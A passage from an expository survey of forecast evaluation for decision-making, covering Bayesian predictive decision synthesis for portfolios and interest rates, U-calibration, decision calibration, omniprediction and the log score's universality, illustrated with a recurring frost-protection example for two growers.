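The improvement comes entirely from 2021, and one year is a very short record for comparing Sharpe ratios.

The narrow ranges suggest that the higher return target, perhaps together with the wide baseline, is a more likely cause of the 2021 gain than tilting. In this version, the return target rose by roughly the same amount for all six sizes of tilt, while the strongest tilt was about 20 times stronger than the weakest. If tilting had produced the gain, the weakest tilt should have produced little of it, but it had the highest Sharpe ratio that year under both limits.

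Tallman and West describe the later versions as superior to the BMA variants, but their yearly figures include only one version of BMA, and its return target does not match that of BPDS on each day. Comparing BPDS with a version of BMA that has the same daily target would show what the weighting itself contributes.

Portfolios based on five-day-ahead forecasts generally did worse than those based on one-day-ahead forecasts. Tallman and West attribute this mainly to the initial weights, which favored models that were accurate one day ahead. Weights like those of Lavine and colleagues, with forecasts scored five days ahead, would address the mismatch.

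### Interest rates and other recent uses

Recent work has borrowed parts of this method for forecasting. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025) uses exponential tilting to make a baseline economic forecast match the averages assumed in a scenario. *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (2026) estimates from data how each forecast's weight should vary with the outcome, and applies this to theatre revenues. One version had the best average log score and CRPS of the four methods compared. Neither application measures whether decisions improved.

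Chernis and colleagues (2024, revised February 2025) apply BPDS to a decision, the setting of US interest rates. They use two models, each of which predicts its variables from past values of all of them. One model covers output, prices and interest rates, and the other adds investment, share prices and a measure of credit risk. Each quarter from 1992, the method recommended a path of interest rates for the next two years. The aims were inflation of 2%, growth of 2.5% and small changes in rates.

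Here the decision also affects the outcome. Models fitted to past behaviour may fail if the central bank does something unprecedented, since people may then change how they behave. Chernis and colleagues therefore give a model more weight if the proposed path of interest rates is plausible under that model's forecasts. The baseline always starts with 10% of the weight, and gets more if the path is implausible under all the models.

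BPDS produced less extreme recommended changes in interest rates than BMA. At the start of the 2008 financial crisis, the BMA recommendations were huge cuts followed by repeated increases. The BPDS recommendations were for somewhat faster cuts than the Federal Reserve made, and from 2010 they were close to actual policy. By then, BMA had given nearly all its weight to the larger model, while BPDS mostly favoured the smaller one.

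The expected utility of the BPDS recommendations was higher than BMA's in virtually every quarter. But each method's expected utility depends on its own forecasts, and BPDS tilts its forecasts toward outcomes with high scores. Its inflation forecasts were narrower than BMA's for much of the period, which Chernis and colleagues attribute partly to a score that reflects policymakers' wish to avoid extreme inflation. That wish justifies a cautious policy but doesn't make extreme inflation less likely. The tilted forecast in the frost example also understated the grower's cost. Realised utility would be a fairer test, but nobody can observe what inflation would have been under interest rates the Federal Reserve never set.

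## What if the decision is unknown or users differ?

In the opening example, a weather service that publishes a single frost forecast has to serve both growers. The grower with cheap protection pays 5 a day more under model A than under model B, while the grower with expensive protection pays 10 a day more under model B than under model A, so either choice leaves one of them worse off. The service also may not know who uses its forecasts or what protection costs them.

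A good score doesn't guarantee that every user benefits. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an event happens half the time. A forecaster always gives it a probability of 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5. But one user can win 0.9 or lose 0.1 by betting on the event, and win 0.1 or lose 0.9 by betting against it. This user earns an average of 0.3 per bet by following the forecaster. A constant forecast of 0.5 would lead the user to bet on the event every time, which earns an average of 0.4.

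Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for any bounded proper score, a forecaster can match the constant forecast on that score and still leave some user worse off. The log score is unbounded and would rule out this forecaster after one mistake, but choosing a model by log score can also leave some users worse off, as in the example of model A and the grower with cheap protection.

### What calibration does and doesn't provide

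Calibrated forecasts are safe for every user to act on. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) describe two benefits in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*. "No surprises" means that users' average loss is what the forecast led them to expect, and "no regrets" means that no other way of acting on the same forecast would have reduced that loss. In the betting example, a calibrated forecaster would forecast 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0 and 1. The user would then bet on the event every time and earn 0.4.

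Recalibration also settles the conflict between the two growers. The service's records would show that frost follows 30% of A's forecasts of 0.15 and 90% of B's forecasts of 0.6. Once the service corrects these forecasts, both models forecast 0.3 on low-risk days and 0.9 on high-risk days, and each grower pays the lower of the two original costs. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) states that calibration guarantees better decisions when two models have the same discriminative power, or ability to tell high-risk cases from low-risk ones.

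But calibration doesn't distinguish between models that differ in this ability. A constant forecast of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, yet the grower with expensive protection has a daily cost of 60 with it instead of 50.

Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, separate the two qualities by dividing a model's average score, where lower is better, into three parts:

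average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the same for every model. The table shows their results for forecasts of the 1% quantile of daily returns on S&P 500 futures from 2008 to the start of 2022. A low p-value is evidence against calibration.

| Model | Average score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Calibration test, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR (uses price changes within the day) | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 0.003 |
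| GARCH | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 0.006 |
| Historical simulation (uses the past 250 days' returns) | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 0.321 |

Historical simulation has by far the worst score and is the only model that passes the test. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that banking rules based on calibration tests could accept this model, which is slow to respond to a crisis, and reject the best one.

### Decision calibration for a group of users

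Calibration is expensive to check when there are many possible outcomes. A model that gives probabilities for seven skin conditions rarely repeats a forecast exactly, so nobody can see how often each forecast was right. The data required can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, therefore introduced decision calibration, which asks for less. A forecast F has this property for a group of users if

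E c(δ(F), Ŷ) = E c(δ(F), Y)

for every cost function c in the group and every decision rule δ that would be best for someone in the group. Here Ŷ follows the forecast and Y is the real outcome, so the forecast has to predict the average cost of each rule correctly.

Other users' decision rules matter because a forecast can correctly predict the cost of a bad decision. Suppose a model gives frost a probability of 0.9 every night, but frost comes on only one night in ten. The grower with cheap protection protects every night, expecting to pay 20 and paying 20. The cost gap that Raeth and Ludwig measured in their weather study would be zero, although never protecting would cost only 10. If the group includes someone who would not protect at 0.9, decision calibration also checks the cost of never protecting, which this model puts at 90 instead of 10. If a model predicts the cost of both rules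 correctly, the grower can use it to choose the cheaper one.

The data needed for decision calibration grow only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes. Zhao and colleagues' method groups forecasts by the action they lead to and compares the average forecast with the average outcome in each group. To correct a model, it repeatedly searches for the decision rule that makes these differences largest and shifts the forecasts to remove them.

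They tested the method on a model that classified images of skin lesions with about 90% accuracy. In a choice between treatment and no treatment, the hospital's loss was generally much greater than the model predicted, but after recalibration the two almost matched. Across 500 random loss functions with three actions each, the gap between predicted and actual loss narrowed within about five steps, but the decisions improved only slightly. The benefits were smaller for images with 1,000 possible categories. The guarantee holds only on average over patients, so a hospital can't promise any individual patient a low expected loss.

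*Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) adds a similar check on the actions that a set of benchmark policies would recommend, so a user can also expect to do about as well as those policies.

### Protecting every possible user

Kleinberg and colleagues proposed U-calibration error, which doesn't depend on a list of users. It is the most that any user with bounded payoffs would lose by trusting the forecasts instead of the base rate (the overall frequency of the event). An evaluator can estimate this maximum to within a factor of two by checking only users who each have a single decision threshold.

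Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, use a stricter measure called Calibration Decision Loss, the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 would gain from recalibrating the forecasts. In their example, half of the rain forecasts are 0.4 and half are 0.6, but it rains after 20% of the 0.4 forecasts and 80% of the 0.6 forecasts. The forecasts are wrong by 0.2 on average, but someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 0.5 loses nothing, because recalibration wouldn't change what they do. A user with a threshold just below 0.4 would gain from recalibration.

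The table applies both comparisons to growers whose crop is worth 100, whatever they pay for protection.

| | Model A | Model B | Always 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst grower's daily loss compared with using the base rate | 7.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst grower's daily loss compared with recalibrated forecasts | 7.50 | 15.00 | 0 |
| Expected Brier score (lower is better) | 0.161 | 0.195 | 0.240 |

No grower does worse with B than with the base rate, so U-calibration favours B over A. Hu and Wu's comparison favours A, because a grower who pays 60 for protection would save 15 a day if B were recalibrated. The constant forecast scores perfectly on both measures, because they penalise a forecast for the harm it can do but don't reward it for being informative.

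A forecaster can keep both errors small without knowing how the outcomes arise. Over T forecasts, Kleinberg and colleagues' method keeps the total U-calibration error to about √T, and Hu and Wu's method achieves nearly the same for their stricter measure. No method can keep the usual calibration error this low, because in the worst case it grows at least as fast as T^0.528. That error adds up the differences between forecasts and observed frequencies, whether or not they affect a decision.

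Testing an existing model is harder. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes forecasts spread between 1/3 and 2/3. No two forecasts in a sample will be identical, so someone with hindsight could "recalibrate" each one to the outcome that followed. For a user whose loss is the squared error, this would appear to reduce the loss by at least 1/9 per forecast, however large the sample. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that no measure can both protect every user who acts on the exact forecast and reliably show, from a sample, that a calibrated model is calibrated.

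One solution is to allow only corrections that keep the forecasts in the same order. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues show that an evaluator can estimate the possible gain from such corrections, and that isotonic regression, a standard way of fitting an order-preserving correction, does nearly as well as the best such correction for every proper loss at once.

Bairaktari and colleagues instead ask users to round forecasts before acting. A simple version rounds each of 1,000 forecasts down to the nearest tenth, which leaves enough cases at each value to compare with the outcomes. But a grower with a threshold of 0.25 would then treat a forecast of 0.29 as 0.2 and leave the crop unprotected. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) obtains guarantees for a weaker form of calibration by adding random noise to the forecasts.

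### One predictor for many losses

A user may have a better alternative than the base rate, such as a simple rule based on location. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) defines a predictor that can compete with such rules. Each user converts its forecast into an action without looking at the data again, and does almost as well, by their own loss function, as the best rule in a benchmark class.

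Training on one loss function doesn't generally achieve this. Suppose an outcome is 0 with probability 0.4 and is otherwise uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1. A model trained on squared error would forecast the mean, 0.54, and one trained on absolute error would forecast the median, 0.83. A user who has only one of these forecasts can't work out the other from it.

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues build omnipredictors through multicalibration, which requires a forecast to be calibrated within many overlapping groups as well as overall. Suppose a model always forecasts a 0.3 chance of frost, and frost comes on half of nights in valleys and a tenth of nights on hills, with equally many nights of each kind. The model is calibrated overall. A user who has crops in both places and can protect them for 20 a night would protect everywhere. A multicalibrated model would forecast 0.5 in valleys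 and 0.1 on hills, so the user would protect only in valleys, which lowers the average cost from 20 a night to 15.

The method needs a learning algorithm that does slightly better than chance whenever a fairly good rule exists. The resulting predictor can be more complex than any benchmark rule. The original guarantee covers convex losses but can fail for others. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes a less demanding approach that combines calibration with multiaccuracy, which only requires forecasts to be right on average within each group. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) uses a version that checks calibration above and below a series of thresholds.

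In *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) examine how many kinds of user one forecaster can serve when outcomes can follow any pattern. The table shows how total regret relative to the best of a finite set of benchmark rules grows over T forecasts, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Losses the forecaster must serve | Growth of total regret |
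|---|---|
| Squared error and log score | Does not grow with T |
| All mixable proper losses | T^(1/3) |
| A finite list of bounded losses | √T |
| All bounded proper losses | T |

Mixable proper losses include squared error, the log score and any proper loss that changes gradually with the forecast. A grower's loss isn't mixable because it jumps at the decision threshold. A single algorithm achieves the first three rates together. After T = 1,000,000 forecasts, T^(1/3) is only 100 and √T is only 1,000.

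The last row is an impossibility result. Even with only two benchmark rules, some user can lose at least 1/12 per forecast on average, however long the forecaster has to learn. In the proof, that user's threshold is chosen after the outcomes are known, so the result describes a worst case. A service that can list its users' possible thresholds in advance can still achieve √T regret, and a longer list raises it only slightly.

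### What decision-based grading assumes about users

These guarantees assume that users know their costs, trust the forecast, choose the best action under it and don't affect the outcome.

Users can misstate their costs. Suppose a grower who pays 20 for protection counts a loss of 30 for the fruit but forgets that frost also damages the trees, so the true loss is 100. On the stated costs, the grower should protect when the forecast risk of frost is above 0.67, and model A is better by 3.50 a day. On the true costs, B is better by 5 a day if the grower notices the mistake and protects above 0.2. If the grower doesn't notice, A is better by 35 a day, because B never forecasts a risk high enough to trigger protection. The evaluator therefore needs to know what the grower will do as well as what frost costs.

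Trust matters because a user may adjust the forecast before acting. If both growers move every forecast halfway towards the base rate of 0.6, A's forecasts become 0.375 and 0.75. The grower with cheap protection then protects every day, as they would with B, and the grower with expensive protection still does better with A, so A is now at least as good as B for both. If the growers learn from experience what each forecast means, as Hu and Wu expect users to do eventually, A and B become equally useful.

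Users may also fail to choose the best action. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, model people who choose an action more often the cheaper it looks:

probability of an action ∝ exp(−β × its expected cost).

With β = 0.2, the grower with cheap protection protects on 27% of low-risk days under model A and on 88% under model B. B's advantage falls from 5 a day to about 3. A score based on this grower's costs isn't proper, as in the earlier example of partial protection, because exaggerating the risk on low-risk days would lower the average cost.

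Imperfect users make decision calibration easier to test. Tang and colleagues consider losses that aren't proportional to the outcome, such as those of risk-averse investors. If users always take the best action, the amount of data needed to test a model grows with the number of outcome features that affect their losses. If users respond gradually, it depends only on the number of actions and the precision required.

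The most serious problems arise when the action changes the outcome. Suppose a hospital correctly forecasts that some patients have a 50% risk of a complication without treatment. Doctors treat everyone whose forecast risk is above 30%, and treatment cuts these patients' risk to 10%. The records then show complications in only 10% of them, so the model looks badly calibrated. Changing their forecast to 10% would improve both the calibration and the log score on these records, but doctors would then stop treating these patients and half of them would have complications. To avoid this, the hospital needs separate forecasts of risk with and without treatment, and reliable evidence on both, ideally from a randomised trial.

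### A general-purpose score

When the use is unknown, the log score offers some protection of its own. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, compare it with other proper scores for yes-or-no events. If a score is smooth and convex in the forecast, the expected shortfall from forecasting q when the truth is p is never more than a fixed multiple of KL(p‖q), the shortfall in log score. For the Brier score,

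(p − q)² ≤ KL(p‖q).

A model that gets close to the truth on the log score therefore also gets close on all these other scores. The reverse doesn't hold, because a forecast of zero for an event with a probability of 0.01 loses only 0.0001 in expected Brier score but has an infinite expected log penalty.

The growers' costs aren't smooth, but an older result, Pinsker's inequality, covers them. A grower with a crop worth 1 can lose at most |p − q| through a wrong forecast, and

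|p − q| ≤ √(KL(p‖q)/2).

For a crop worth 100, this means that no grower can lose more than 13.4 a day on average through A's errors or 23.8 through B's. The actual maximum losses are 7.50 and 15. The model with the lower limit has the better log score. Painsky and Wornell note that this generality has a drawback, because the log score's shortfall can disappear more slowly than that of other scores as the forecast approaches the truth.

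Critics reply that a general-purpose score still implies a particular mix of users. Under the log score, decision thresholds from 1% to 10% count about as much as those from 50% to 92%, while under the Brier score the lower range counts less than a quarter as much as the higher one. Doctors deciding on a biopsy may care only about thresholds between 5% and 20%. For such cases, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) provides versions of both scores that average only over a plausible range of thresholds.

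Many evaluators make a narrower assumption without stating it. Flores and colleagues used an AI model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers graded yes-or-no classifiers by accuracy, the share of correct answers. Accuracy gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary treatment, which suits only a user with a threshold of 0.5. Waghmare and Ziegel think evaluators have to choose a score with the application in mind.

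Even when the service knows every user's costs, it has to decide how much weight to give each user. With one grower who has cheap protection and one who doesn't, A costs them a total of 75 a day and B costs 80. With three growers who have cheap protection and one who doesn't, A costs 125 and B costs 120.
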